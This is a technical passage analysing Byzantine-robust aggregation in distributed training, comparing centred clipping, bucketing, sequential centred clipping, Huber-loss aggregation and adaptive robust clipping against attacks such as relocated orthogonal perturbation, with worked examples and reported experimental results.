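Checking angles in addition to lengths might seem an obvious repair. Özfatura and colleagues tested how an attack of this kind would look to a server that did so. They trained on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of data at every worker, used centred clipping, and measured the average cosine similarity of the honest mean and of the attack with the reference point:

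| Radius τ | Momentum β | Honest mean | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

In all six settings, the attack was closer in direction to the reference v than the honest mean was. The difference was smallest at τ = 1 and β = 0.99, where the attack was about 74 degrees from v and the honest mean about 88 degrees. A server that discarded the updates pointing farthest from v would tend to discard honest ones first.

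The attack's high similarity follows from its construction. An update made of v plus a perpendicular vector a has a similarity with v of

‖v‖/√(‖v‖² + ‖a‖²)

which is always positive. If the two have equal length, it is 0.71. In the earlier example, an individual honest update contains noise of length 10, so if v has length 1 the honest update's similarity with it is only about 0.1.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the low honest values at β = 0.99, because the average of the honest updates changes little between rounds at that setting. A reference that followed this average closely would have a similarity near 1, not 0.3 or 0.04, so the reference must have pointed in a very different direction. The attackers may have turned it, or clipping may have kept it from catching up with the honest average. The feedback described above would produce both effects at once.

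### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the previous aggregate, which it can compute from two successive versions of the model and the step size. Workers receive the model during training, and Özfatura and colleagues say the step size is easy to predict. In a federated system that selects different workers each round, one Byzantine worker might miss a version of the model, but colluding workers could share what they receive. If the server uses a more complicated rule to turn the aggregate into a step, the attacker must also know that rule.

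The attacker's estimate of v does not have to be exact. If the attacker's value for the step size is 10% too high, the estimate is about 9% too short. For a reference of length 1, the error is 0.09, which is almost the whole radius if τ = 0.1. But if the attacker adds a perturbation of length 10 to its estimate, the error is less than 1% of the offset from v. The server shortens this offset but keeps its direction, which is almost exactly the one the attacker wanted.

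The default version of ROP also uses the honest mean to choose its target, and the attackers can predict this mean if they have the training data. If they instead use v as both target and location, they need no information about the current honest updates, and Özfatura and colleagues report that this version is also quite effective. They also don't need the radius, or the standard deviations that determine the shift in "A Little Is Enough".

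An attacker who knows only the models the server sends out and how the server updates them has much less information than the attackers in Karimireddy and colleagues' threat model.

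## Random and hidden reference points

A reference-point attack works because every worker can calculate the point the server will clip around. Özfatura and colleagues conclude that the server should make this point hard to predict. Attackers who don't know the point cannot place their updates next to it, so clipping should again weaken those updates. The proposed defence builds on bucketing, an earlier method that uses random groups for a different purpose.

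### Bucketing

Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups before the server applies a robust aggregator. Karimireddy and colleagues designed it to stop medians and Krum from ignoring honest workers with unusual data. With buckets of size s, the server does the following:

1. It shuffles the n updates and cuts the list into n/s buckets, rounded up.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
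3. It applies the aggregator to the bucket averages instead of the original updates.

In an earlier example, honest workers each sent +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the median differed from their mean of 0. Averaging their values in buckets of two gives 0 with probability 1/2, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. With many workers, the median of these averages is almost certainly 0.

Averaging s independent updates divides the honest spread ρ² by s, but one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole bucket, so the contaminated share can rise from δ to sδ. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to 5 (38%) are contaminated. Buckets of three give 9 averages, so 5 contaminated ones are a majority. With random shuffling, all five attackers land in different buckets of three in about 36% of rounds, and a median can fail in any of those rounds.

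Without bucketing, the error bound for medians is a constant times ρ², even with few attackers. Bucketing lowers it to a constant times ρ²/s. Karimireddy and colleagues choose s = δₘₐₓ/δ, rounded down, where δₘₐₓ is the largest Byzantine share the aggregator can handle. The error is then of order δρ², the lowest order possible. In their result, δₘₐₓ can be just below ½ for both medians and just below ¼ for Krum. For the coordinate-wise median, the bound also grows with the number of parameters.

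Centred clipping already has an error of order δρ² when its radius is right. Bucketing multiplies δ by s and divides ρ² by s, which leaves the product unchanged, so this bound gives no reason to combine the two. The experiments show the same pattern. Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their MNIST tests with different data at each worker and buckets of two:

| Aggregator | No attack, without buckets | No attack, with buckets | Mimic attack, without buckets | Mimic attack, with buckets |
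|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The medians and Krum improved by 3 to 15 percentage points without an attack and by 12 to 16 under the mimic attack. Centred clipping gained at most one point. A fifth of the workers were Byzantine in the mimic test, so with buckets of two, up to about 40% of the buckets could contain a Byzantine worker, well above the limit in Krum's guarantee. Krum still improved, but only to 53%.

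Karimireddy and colleagues also tested bucketing with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, under five attacks, including "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation. Bucketing helped almost every aggregator, and momentum alone was not enough against those two attacks. In another test with 53 workers and centred clipping, larger buckets sped up training, but buckets of two already worked well.

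Allouah and colleagues object that random groups reduce heterogeneity only on average. Suppose four honest workers always send 0 and four always send 10. Random pairs match every 0 with another 0 about 9% of the time, and the bucket averages are then as far apart as the original updates. Allouah and colleagues argue that these rounds give attackers their best opportunity. An attacker cannot target these rounds if the server shuffles after receiving the updates, but one who pushes in the same direction every round will still benefit from them. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, had consistently lower error in their test.

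When the server applies one-step centred clipping to bucket averages, it still clips around the previous aggregate v, which every worker knows, so bucketing does not hide the reference point. With 13 buckets, the five attackers can move the result by up to 5τ/13, or about 0.38τ, compared with 0.2τ when the server clips each update separately.

### Sequential centred clipping

Özfatura and colleagues combine buckets with a reference that moves during the round. Their method, sequential centred clipping or S-CC, works as follows:

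1. The server starts with the previous aggregate v as its reference.
2. It sorts the workers by the cosine similarity between their updates and this reference. It then cuts the sorted list into as many clusters as there are places in a bucket.
3. It fills each bucket by drawing one worker at random from each cluster, without using any worker twice.
4. It averages the updates in the first bucket and clips that average to within τ of the reference. The result becomes the new reference.
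5. It repeats step 4 with each remaining bucket. The last result is the round's aggregate, which moves the model and becomes the starting reference for the next round.

In the experiments, a bucket had three places. With 25 workers, this gives eight full buckets and one with a single worker.

The draw determines which workers share a bucket, and therefore the next reference. An attacker cannot predict the draw, so it cannot calculate the references for later buckets. The sorting is meant to put colluding workers in different buckets. Attackers who send similar updates have similar angles to the reference, so they tend to land in the same cluster, and each bucket takes only one worker from that cluster.

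Unlike ordinary centred clipping, this rule updates the reference after each bucket, which affects the result. Suppose the updates are single numbers, the reference starts at 0, τ is 1, and three buckets have averages of 3, 0.5 and 4. The server clips 3 to 1, so the reference moves to 1. The next average, 0.5, is within 1 of the reference, so the server doesn't clip it. The reference becomes 0.5, which removes the effect of the first bucket. The server then clips 4 to 1.5, which becomes the final reference.

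With a very large radius, the server would clip nothing and return the last bucket's average. For 25 workers, that would be one worker's update, and that worker would be Byzantine a fifth of the time. With a smaller radius, more buckets influence the result, but it still depends on their order. No radius τ makes S-CC return the plain average in general, even when every worker is honest, so S-CC does not meet the definition of robustness that requires an exact average when δ = 0.

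### The reported results

Özfatura and colleagues tested S-CC on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. They report that it raised accuracy under every attack, whether or not the workers had the same kind of data. Without momentum, S-CC was the only aggregator they tested that was equally robust in both data settings. They recommend combining it with worker momentum of β = 0.9, which they say brings accuracy close to that of training without attackers. Their paper plots these results but gives no numerical accuracies for S-CC.

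They also say that a variant with "double clipping" fully restores accuracy under relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP) at every β. Under the other attacks, it was about as accurate as ordinary centred clipping, so they recommend the standard version.

The paper does not define double clipping. It may mean that the server clips each update before averaging the bucket and then clips the average, since the pseudocode for S-CC averages a quantity that elsewhere denotes a clipped update. If both clips used the same reference and radius, the second would have no effect, because an average of points inside a ball is also inside it. The first clip may therefore use v and the second the moving reference.

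Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that S-CC becomes less robust when attackers are spread over several clusters. They expect this mainly with the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which places false updates near the honest mean. When honest updates vary a lot, the angle between that mean and the reference can vary too, and some buckets may then contain more than one attacker. If two attackers are in one cluster and three in another, an average of about 0.7 buckets per round contain an attacker from each. The recommended β = 0.9 is meant to reduce this problem by making honest updates more alike.

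### Nine steps instead of one

S-CC changes how far the reference can move in a round, as well as how predictable it is. One-step centred clipping moves the aggregate by at most τ in a round. In S-CC with nine buckets, the reference can move by up to τ nine times, for a total of up to 9τ. This calculation and those below are not from the paper.

The extra reach helps the server even when there is no secret to protect. In the earlier example of identical honest updates at distance 10 from v, one-step clipping with τ = 1 needs at least ten rounds to reach them, while S-CC could reach them in two. This kind of problem also occurs in practice when the radius is small. Özfatura and colleagues found that ordinary centred clipping failed on CIFAR-10 without any attackers when τ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and each worker had different data.

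The effect of reach also shows up in their tests of ordinary centred clipping with two radii. Raising τ from 0.1 to 1 lets the aggregate move ten times as far in a round but leaves the reference just as predictable. With β = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Same data, τ = 0.1 | Same data, τ = 1 | Different data, τ = 0.1 | Different data, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping | 81.0% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |
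| Bit-flipping | 78.7% | 82.3% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 72.0% | 86.3% | 66.0% | 84.5% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 72.2% | 80.1% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| ROP | 39.8% | 46.2% | 23.2% | 23.6% |

S-CC raised accuracy under all five attacks, though only negligibly under ROP with different data. Four of these attacks do not use the reference point, so the gains against them are unlikely to come from keeping that point secret and are more simply explained by S-CC's greater reach.

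Against ROP, however, a tenfold increase in radius barely helped ordinary clipping, because the attackers could also push ten times as far. A larger radius therefore doesn't explain S-CC's reported success against ROP. Secrecy might explain it, but so might the fact that S-CC averages updates before clipping them.

### How a long update can control its bucket

Against ordinary centred clipping, attackers who start from v gain nothing by making their perturbation longer than the clipping radius. S-CC averages a false update with two honest ones before clipping, so a longer perturbation gives the attacker more control over the direction of the bucket's average.

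In the worked example from the previous section, the honest mean h is at distance 1 from v, and 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine. With β = 0.9, the noise in each honest update has length 2.3. The clipping radius τ is 0.1, one of the two radii in the experiments. The attackers all send v + a, where a is perpendicular to h − v.

Suppose a has length 1, the default in Özfatura and colleagues' tests. In a bucket with one attacker and two honest workers, the average lies 0.33 sideways from v and 0.67 towards h, plus noise of length about 1.1. When the server clips this offset to length 0.1, the reference moves only about 0.025 sideways and 0.05 towards h.

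If a has length 100, the bucket average moves about 33 sideways. Clipping still shortens the step to 0.1, but nearly all of that step is now sideways, so the attacker controls the bucket even though it also contains two honest workers.

Over a whole round, five buckets contain an attacker, three contain only honest workers, and one honest worker is left over. If the contaminated buckets alternate with the others, the totals are approximately:

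| Defence and length of a | Movement towards h | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| One-step clipping, length 1 or 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| S-CC, length 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| S-CC, length 100 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Against the short perturbation, S-CC moves the reference about twelve times as far towards h, and the ratio of sideways to helpful movement falls from about 60% to about 30%. This improvement does not depend on secrecy, because the calculation would be the same if the attackers knew the draw and still sent v + a.

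Against the long perturbation, the attackers push the reference twice as far sideways as it moves towards h. They also push it more than 20 times as far as they could under one-step clipping. The result is worse without momentum, where the reference moves about 0.07 towards h and 0.48 sideways.

The sorting step makes this attack more reliable. Identical false updates have the same angle to v, so they are adjacent in the sorted list. If they all fall into one cluster, they go into five different buckets. Separating the attackers prevents them from combining short updates, but a single attacker can control a bucket with a long update. The attackers then control five of the nine buckets, although they make up only a fifth of the workers.

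Özfatura and colleagues tested perturbations of different lengths against ordinary centred clipping but did not report the same test for S-CC, where length should matter much more. That test would be easy to run because it requires changing only one setting of their attack.

A server could limit the damage by clipping each update around the current reference before averaging the bucket. One attacker could then move the average of a bucket of three by at most τ/3. But this would remove the advantage against short perturbations, because the server would again shorten noisy honest updates more than false ones.

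### What secrecy is worth

Even without the long-update attack, S-CC hides its references only slightly. The first bucket uses v as its reference. Each later reference is at most τ from the one before, so the ninth bucket's reference lies within 8τ of v, and the final aggregate lies within 9τ. With τ = 0.1, an attacker who assumes that every reference is at v is wrong by at most 0.8. If the attacker's update has moved the bucket average by 33 to one side, this error changes the direction of the clipped step by less than 1.5 degrees.

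A larger random displacement would not solve the problem, because attackers can use a larger perturbation. Suppose the server adds a secret vector of length 3 to v and clips individual updates around the result. In a model with many parameters, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the attackers' perturbation. A perturbation of length 1 therefore puts their update √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 from the hidden reference, and after clipping only 32% of the permitted length goes in the attackers' direction. With a perturbation of length 100, over 99.9% of it does.

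The honest workers cannot compensate in the same way, so hiding the reference weakens only them in the example with β = 0.9 and τ = 1. The secret vector lengthens an honest offset from 2.5 to 3.9, and after clipping the honest workers move the aggregate 0.20 towards h instead of 0.32. The attackers still move it 0.20 sideways by sending long updates.

Secrecy has more value if attackers must keep their updates short, perhaps because the server also checks for unusual lengths. Özfatura and colleagues' tests of different versions of ROP give some idea of how much. They varied the direction to which the perturbation was at right angles and the point to which the attackers added it. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, ordinary centred clipping reached these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

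| Perturbation at right angles to | Added to | β = 0.9, same data | β = 0.99, same data | β = 0.9, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean h | h | 69.4% | 71.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.9v + 0.1h | h | 63.6% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| 0.9v + 0.1h | v | 46.2% | 49.3% | 28.9% |

The attackers in the top row don't use v. With β = 0.9 and the same data, their attack leaves accuracy at 69.4%, which is 23 percentage points higher than under the default version of ROP but still far below normal. In another of the paper's tests, one attacker using "A Little Is Enough" left accuracy at 87.7%. Measured against that figure, knowledge of the reference accounts for a little over half of ROP's damage. The share is similar with β = 0.99 and about half when workers have different data.

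These figures may overstate the value of secrecy, because an attacker who doesn't know v has other options. In the β = 0.9 test with the same data, tilting the perturbation backwards by 30 degrees lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 65.4%, and the attacker still used only the honest mean.

Hiding the honest updates from attackers may not help much either. In a 2024 paper on attacks that exploit a network's structure, Özfatura and colleagues tested attackers that used only their own data and knew nothing about honest workers' gradients. Their attacks were at least as strong as those with full information. The test used a different attack from ROP, but it shows that attackers can sometimes estimate what the server tries to hide.

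The server could also hide which aggregator it will use. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustTailor, a method that treats training as a game in which the server chooses from a set of aggregators. An attacker who knows the set must then find an update that does damage under several of these aggregators, which is a stricter requirement than guessing a reference point within a small ball.

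### Independent tests of S-CC

Özfatura and colleagues do not prove a bound on S-CC's error or test any attack designed against it. In their 2024 paper, they test a new attack on eight defences, including ordinary centred clipping but not S-CC.

Benjamin and colleagues tested ordinary centred clipping, a version with random buckets and S-CC under seven attacks. Five workers trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with different data at each worker, and two of the five were Byzantine. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

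| Attack | Centred clipping | With random buckets | S-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Label-flipping | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Mimic | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fang | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Scaling | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MinMax | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The Fang attack pushes each parameter against the direction honest training would move it. Scaling enlarges the false updates, and MinMax adjusts its strength in every round. All three attacks made training collapse under every version of centred clipping. A model scores about 0.02 if it assigns every image to the same one of ten classes.

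S-CC did much better than the other two versions against "A Little Is Enough", the attack that S-CC's designers considered the method's weak point, but it did worse than ordinary centred clipping under inner-product manipulation. Random bucketing did worst overall, with an average score of 0.32 across the eight rows, the same as plain averaging. Five workers fill at most three buckets, so two attackers can contaminate most of them. Benjamin and colleagues give this as a reason why bucketing is risky with few workers.

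They repeated the comparison with satellite images split among seven workers and images of skin lesions split among six. Two workers were Byzantine in each case, and training started from models already trained on other images. The average scores, again including the runs without an attack, were:

| Dataset | Plain average | Centred clipping | With random buckets | S-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
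| Satellite images | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Skin lesions | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On the satellite and skin images, S-CC did worse than using no defence. Its largest shortfall on the satellite images was under label-flipping, where it scored 0.50, compared with 0.89 for ordinary centred clipping. With no attack, it was slightly worse than plain averaging, scoring 0.96 against 0.98 on the satellite images and 0.72 against 0.77 on the skin lesions. These results are consistent with its dependence on the order of the buckets, which can give some honest workers much more influence than others.

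The tests by Benjamin and colleagues do not reproduce the conditions that Özfatura and colleagues recommend. Each worker trained for a full pass through its data between rounds and then reset its optimiser, so it carried no momentum from one round to the next. Between 29% and 40% of the workers were Byzantine, compared with 20% in the original S-CC tests. The tests also did not include ROP, the attack that S-CC was designed to stop.

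The scaling results are consistent with the long-update weakness but cannot confirm it, because ordinary centred clipping also collapsed under scaling on CIFAR-10, even though it should limit an update of any length. The clipping radius may have been too large for these updates, in which case all three versions would fail for the same reason.

Benjamin and colleagues confirm that S-CC takes little computation. With 256 workers and a network of 11.2 million parameters, one aggregation took about 70 seconds on an ordinary processor, the same as centred clipping, while Krum took about 27 minutes.

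## Setting the reference and radius from the current updates

Sequential centred clipping moves the reference several times in a round, but it starts from the previous aggregate and its result depends on the order of the buckets. A server can avoid both problems by repeating the ordinary clipping step on all the current updates until the reference stops moving. In most cases the final reference does not depend on the starting point.

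### Clipping until the reference stops moving

The reference v stops moving when the clipped offsets cancel:

clip_τ(x₁ − v) + … + clip_τ(xₙ − v) = 0

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* treats centred clipping as a method for solving this equation. Its solutions are also the points that minimise

H(v) = φ(‖x₁ − v‖) + … + φ(‖xₙ − v‖)

where φ(u) is ½u² if u ≤ τ and τu − ½τ² if u is larger. This φ is the Huber loss, which rises like a squared distance near an update and like a plain distance farther away. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, aggregate updates by minimising it directly. As τ approaches zero, the solution approaches the geometric median, whereas a single clipping step stays at the old reference.

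Each term of H is convex, so every local minimum of H is a global minimum. One clipping step is a gradient-descent step on H of size 1/n. The gradient of H changes slowly enough that a step of this size never overshoots, so repeated steps converge to a minimum from any starting point.

The starting point then has no effect on the result if three conditions hold:

- The server repeats the step until v has practically stopped.
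- It keeps the same τ throughout, and τ does not depend on the starting point.
- H has only one minimum.

The third condition rarely fails. It does fail if four workers send 0, 0, 10 and 10 and τ = 1. For any v between 1 and 9, two updates pull v toward 0 and two pull it equally toward 10, so every point in that range is a minimum. This happens only when all the updates lie on one line and equal numbers pull in each direction, which requires an even number of workers.

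In an earlier example, four honest workers sent 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4, which average 1.4, and a Byzantine worker sent −60. Repeated clipping gives these results:

| Radius τ | One step from v = 1 | One step from v = 0 | Repeated steps from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −0.68 | −0.88 | −1.10 |
| 1,000 | −10.88 | −10.88 | −10.88 |

Repeating the clipping removes the dependence on v but not on τ. With τ = 10, repetition makes the result worse because the Byzantine worker exerts its full influence at every step.

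Wang and colleagues prove that Huber aggregation and centred clipping are equivalent and have the same robustness guarantee. This can be true only of repeated clipping, because a single step is not robust if v is far from the honest updates, as an earlier example showed.

### What a coordinated minority can still do

Attacking the reference point gives no special advantage against repeated clipping, because the previous aggregate does not affect the result. However, the attackers can still agree on a direction, and clipping does not filter updates by direction.

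In the worked example used for relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), the honest mean h is at distance 1 from the previous aggregate, 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine and τ = 1. Suppose the attackers all send very long updates at right angles to the move towards h. Each then pulls sideways with the full force τ wherever v goes. If g is the sideways distance from h and s is the length of the noise in an honest update, and the server clips the honest updates too, the pulls balance when

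0.8 × g/√(g² + s²) = 0.2

This equation also gave the long-run drift of one-step clipping. One-step clipping took about 30 rounds to get most of the way to that error, while repeated clipping gets there in one.

| Momentum β | One step: towards h | One step: sideways | Repeated: towards h | Repeated: sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |

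The server now reaches the honest mean immediately instead of trailing behind it, but the ratio of sideways to useful movement hardly changes, going from 2.5 to 2.6 without momentum and from 0.31 to 0.25 with β = 0.99. By default, ROP adds a perturbation of length 1 to the previous aggregate. This does a little less damage at β = 0.99, with a sideways error of 0.18, but attackers can make up the difference by using a longer perturbation.

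Repeating the clipping step lets the server use a small radius safely. With β = 0.99, reducing τ from 1 to about 0.7 lowers the sideways error from 0.25 to 0.18, and reducing τ further does not change the error. One-step clipping with a very small radius can fail to keep up with the honest updates, as it did in Özfatura and colleagues' test with τ = 0.1 and no attackers.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that has the same form as the balance point. Suppose each worker computes its gradient from m samples, there are N samples in total and the model has d parameters. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the error of the Huber aggregate is at most

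(δ/√(m(1 − 2δ)) + 1/√N) × √d

The second term is sampling error that would remain even without attackers. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, the first term is 0.26/√m and the second is 0.20/√m, so they are similar in size.

The square of the attackers' term is of order δ², which is smaller than the δρ² that Karimireddy and colleagues proved unavoidable. The two results are compatible because the proof of the δρ² limit uses honest updates that are occasionally very large, while Zhao and colleagues assume that large deviations are exponentially rare. Zhao and colleagues also assume at first that all workers have the same kind of data, and extend the analysis only to workers whose data differ moderately.

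Their radius is roughly the distance between a typical honest gradient and the true one, which is √(d/m) times the noise in a single sample, times a logarithmic factor. Setting it requires the noise level but not δ. Workers with more data get a smaller radius because their honest gradients should be more accurate. This assumes that the server has an accurate count of each worker's data.

### Repeated clipping in practice

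*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* tested repeated clipping on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, 7 of them Byzantine. The server repeated the clipping steps until the result converged to a tolerance of one in a million, because limiting the number of steps could significantly reduce the final model's quality. This contradicts Karimireddy and colleagues, who found that one, three and five steps gave similar accuracy.

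In one of the attacks, all the attackers send very long vectors in the same random direction, much like the sideways push described above. The paper reports that centred clipping and the two medians, run on a trusted server, failed under most of the attacks. This is unsurprising with 44% of the workers Byzantine. At that share, the balance formula for small radii gives an error 1.24 times as long as the honest noise, compared with 0.26 times at 20%.

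The paper's own system has no trusted server. Each worker aggregates one slice of the gradient, and randomly chosen workers recompute others' gradients to expose false ones. The system usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps of the attack's start, and the model then recovered. With τ = 10, which clipped almost no honest vectors, training was most sensitive to very long updates. With τ = 1, which clipped almost half, it was sensitive to "A Little Is Enough", and two workers instead of one had to run checks each round. The paper appeared the year before ROP and does not test it.

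Workers can use the stopping equation for these checks without exchanging their full gradients again. After a worker announces its aggregate, the others draw a random direction, and each publishes one number, the component of its own clipped offset along that direction. If the aggregate is correct, these numbers must add up to zero.

The number of steps a server needs depends mainly on how many updates it clips. If all the honest updates in the example lie within the radius, each step removes 80% of the remaining error, and nine steps reduce it by a factor of a million. Without momentum and with τ = 1, the server clips every honest update and each step removes only about 8%, so it needs about 170 steps for the same reduction. With τ = 0.1, it needs roughly 1,800. When the server clips most updates, a method that Zhao and colleagues adapt from Weiszfeld's algorithm takes longer steps and needs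 far fewer of them.

Unlike one-step clipping, repeated clipping also requires the server to keep all the updates until it finishes, and the server can no longer compute the result from a single secure sum.

### Starting from a median or mixing first

A server that is limited to one clipping step could start from the coordinate-wise median of the current updates. Attackers would then gain nothing from knowing the previous aggregate, but they could attack the median instead. In the example without momentum, "A Little Is Enough" moves the median 2.5 away from the honest mean, and one clipping step with τ = 1 corrects only about 0.2 of that error. If the server repeats the step until the estimate stops changing, starting from the median doesn't change the result and only saves some steps.

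Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its neighbours in groups of n − f before aggregation, needs no starting point. Allouah and colleagues restate its guarantee for both medians, Krum and the trimmed mean:

κ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) × (1 + (1 + f/(n − 2f))²)

With 25 workers, this compares with the bounds for a median without mixing as follows:

| Byzantine workers | Median | Median after mixing |
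|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 36 | 53 |

The proven benefit is large with one attacker and small with five. With ten, the bound for mixing is worse.

Attackers can get their updates into the mixed averages by keeping them close to the honest mean. As in the earlier attack on Krum, let s be the length of the honest noise. A false update less than s from the mean is closer to each honest update than the other honest updates are. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, each average of 20 updates then includes all five false ones and moves by a quarter of their shift. Every mixed update shifts by the same amount in the same direction, so the aggregator that follows cannot remove the shift.

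The attackers can therefore move the result by almost s/4, or 2.5 without momentum. The median also moved by 2.5 and repeated clipping by 2.6. With this share of attackers, the choice among the three methods matters much less than how noisy the honest updates are.

### Why a fixed radius cannot be robust

Repeated clipping still needs a suitable radius. An earlier example showed that with a fixed radius, attackers can shift the result even when all honest updates are identical.

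Allouah and colleagues prove a similar result for another common use of clipping, in which the server first shortens every update to a maximum length C and then applies a robust aggregator. The reference point here is zero. They show that this combination is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ if C is fixed in advance:

1. Let all n − f honest workers send the same vector x, with length 2C.
2. Clipping turns each of these into x/2.
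3. The honest vectors are still identical, so a robust aggregator has to return x/2.
4. The error is half the length of x, or C, but the honest variance is zero. No multiple of zero can cover it.

The problem also appeared in their experiments, which split MNIST so that each honest worker had images of only one or two digits, and used a trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing. With 10 honest workers and 3 attackers, a limit of C = 2 worked well when the attackers reversed the honest mean, but training collapsed when they used wrong labels. In another test with 15 workers, C = 2 was the best fixed limit when the workers' data differed less and there were 3 attackers. With 4 attackers, its accuracy under the worst attack fell below 50%. When the data differed most, C = 20 did better, because honest gradients became longer and the smaller limit distorted them.

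### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah and colleagues propose adaptive robust clipping, or ARC, which sets the limit from the lengths of the current updates. It works as follows:

1. The server sorts the n updates by length.
2. It calculates k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down.
3. It shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, which becomes the limit C.
4. It applies a robust aggregator to the result.

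With 25 workers and 5 attackers, k = 8, so the server shortens the eight longest updates to a limit, the length of the ninth-longest update. If all five attackers send enormous vectors, the ninth-longest update is the fourth-longest honest one. If they all send zero, it is the ninth-longest honest one. The attackers can move the limit only between these two lengths.

In general, the limit never exceeds the length of the longest honest update:

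1. The difference between 2(f/n)(n − f) and f is f(1 − 2f/n), which is positive when there are attackers but fewer than half the workers are Byzantine.
2. Since f is a whole number, k is at least f after rounding down.
3. At least k + 1 updates are as long as C or longer, and k + 1 is at least f + 1.
4. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest.

ARC needs a robust aggregator after it because it does not make a plain average robust. In the first example of five two-dimensional vectors, k is 1, so the server shortens (−60, 0) to (−3.16, 0), matching the length of the next longest vector. The plain average becomes (1.37, 0), which points in the same direction as the honest average of (2.5, 0) but is only about half as long.

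If that aggregator is (f, κ)-robust, the combination is robust with κ + 2f/(n − 2f). The extra term comes from the honest updates that the server shortens. Allouah and colleagues show that the squared shift in the honest average is at most the honest variance times the ratio of shortened to unshortened honest updates. With 25 workers and 5 attackers, the server shortens at most 8 honest updates and leaves at least 12 unchanged, so κ rises by at most 8/12, or 0.67. In the lemma's example, where the honest updates are identical, the limit is never below their common length, so ARC does not distort them.

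The general guarantee is therefore slightly worse with ARC than without it. The benefit depends on the state of the model at the start of training. After ARC, the aggregate is no longer than the longest honest gradient, provided that the aggregator never returns a vector longer than its longest input. The server can ensure this by clipping the output. The coordinate-wise median alone can return a vector longer than every honest gradient. For example, if two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a Byzantine worker sends (1, 1), the median is (1, 1), which is about 1.4 times as long as either honest gradient.

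Limiting the size of each step restricts how far attackers can push the model into regions where honest gradients are very large. This matters when the differences between workers grow with the gradient, as the (G, B) condition allows. Under that condition, the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²) if the initial gradients can be arbitrarily large. ARC can tolerate a larger Byzantine share if the honest gradients start small. Its bound on the squared gradient is of order κ(G² + B²ρ₀²), where ρ₀ is the largest norm an honest gradient can reach during training. This bound is finite for any Byzantine share below one half.

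The bound may still be too large to be useful, because ρ₀ is the largest initial honest gradient norm multiplied by an exponential factor, which can be enormous if the initial loss is far above its minimum or the loss curves sharply. The theorem that ARC beats the general lower limit on the error also applies only when the Byzantine share is less than 0.16% below the breakdown point. These results show that a good initial model can help, but they do not explain the size of the improvement in the experiments.

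### How much ARC helped

Allouah and colleagues tested ARC with worker momentum of β = 0.9 and nearest-neighbour mixing in every run. They used five attacks: reversing the honest mean, label-flipping, mimic, inner-product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough". In the last two, the attackers searched each round for the strength that moved the aggregate farthest from the honest mean.

The results for CIFAR-10 come from 17 workers, only one of them Byzantine. They show the best accuracy during training under whichever attack did most damage, for two levels of difference between the workers' data:

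| Aggregator after mixing | Moderate differences, no clipping | Moderate differences, ARC | Large differences, no clipping | Large differences, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| MultiKrum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Without attackers, training reached 76.5% and 70%. The differences between aggregators almost disappear with ARC.

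On MNIST with 10 honest workers and one attacker, ARC raised the worst-case accuracy from about 15% to over 85% when each honest worker had only one or two digits. When the workers' data differed less, ARC made little difference with 3 or fewer attackers, but with 7 attackers among 17 workers it raised the accuracy of the trimmed mean and geometric median from below 40% to above 80%.

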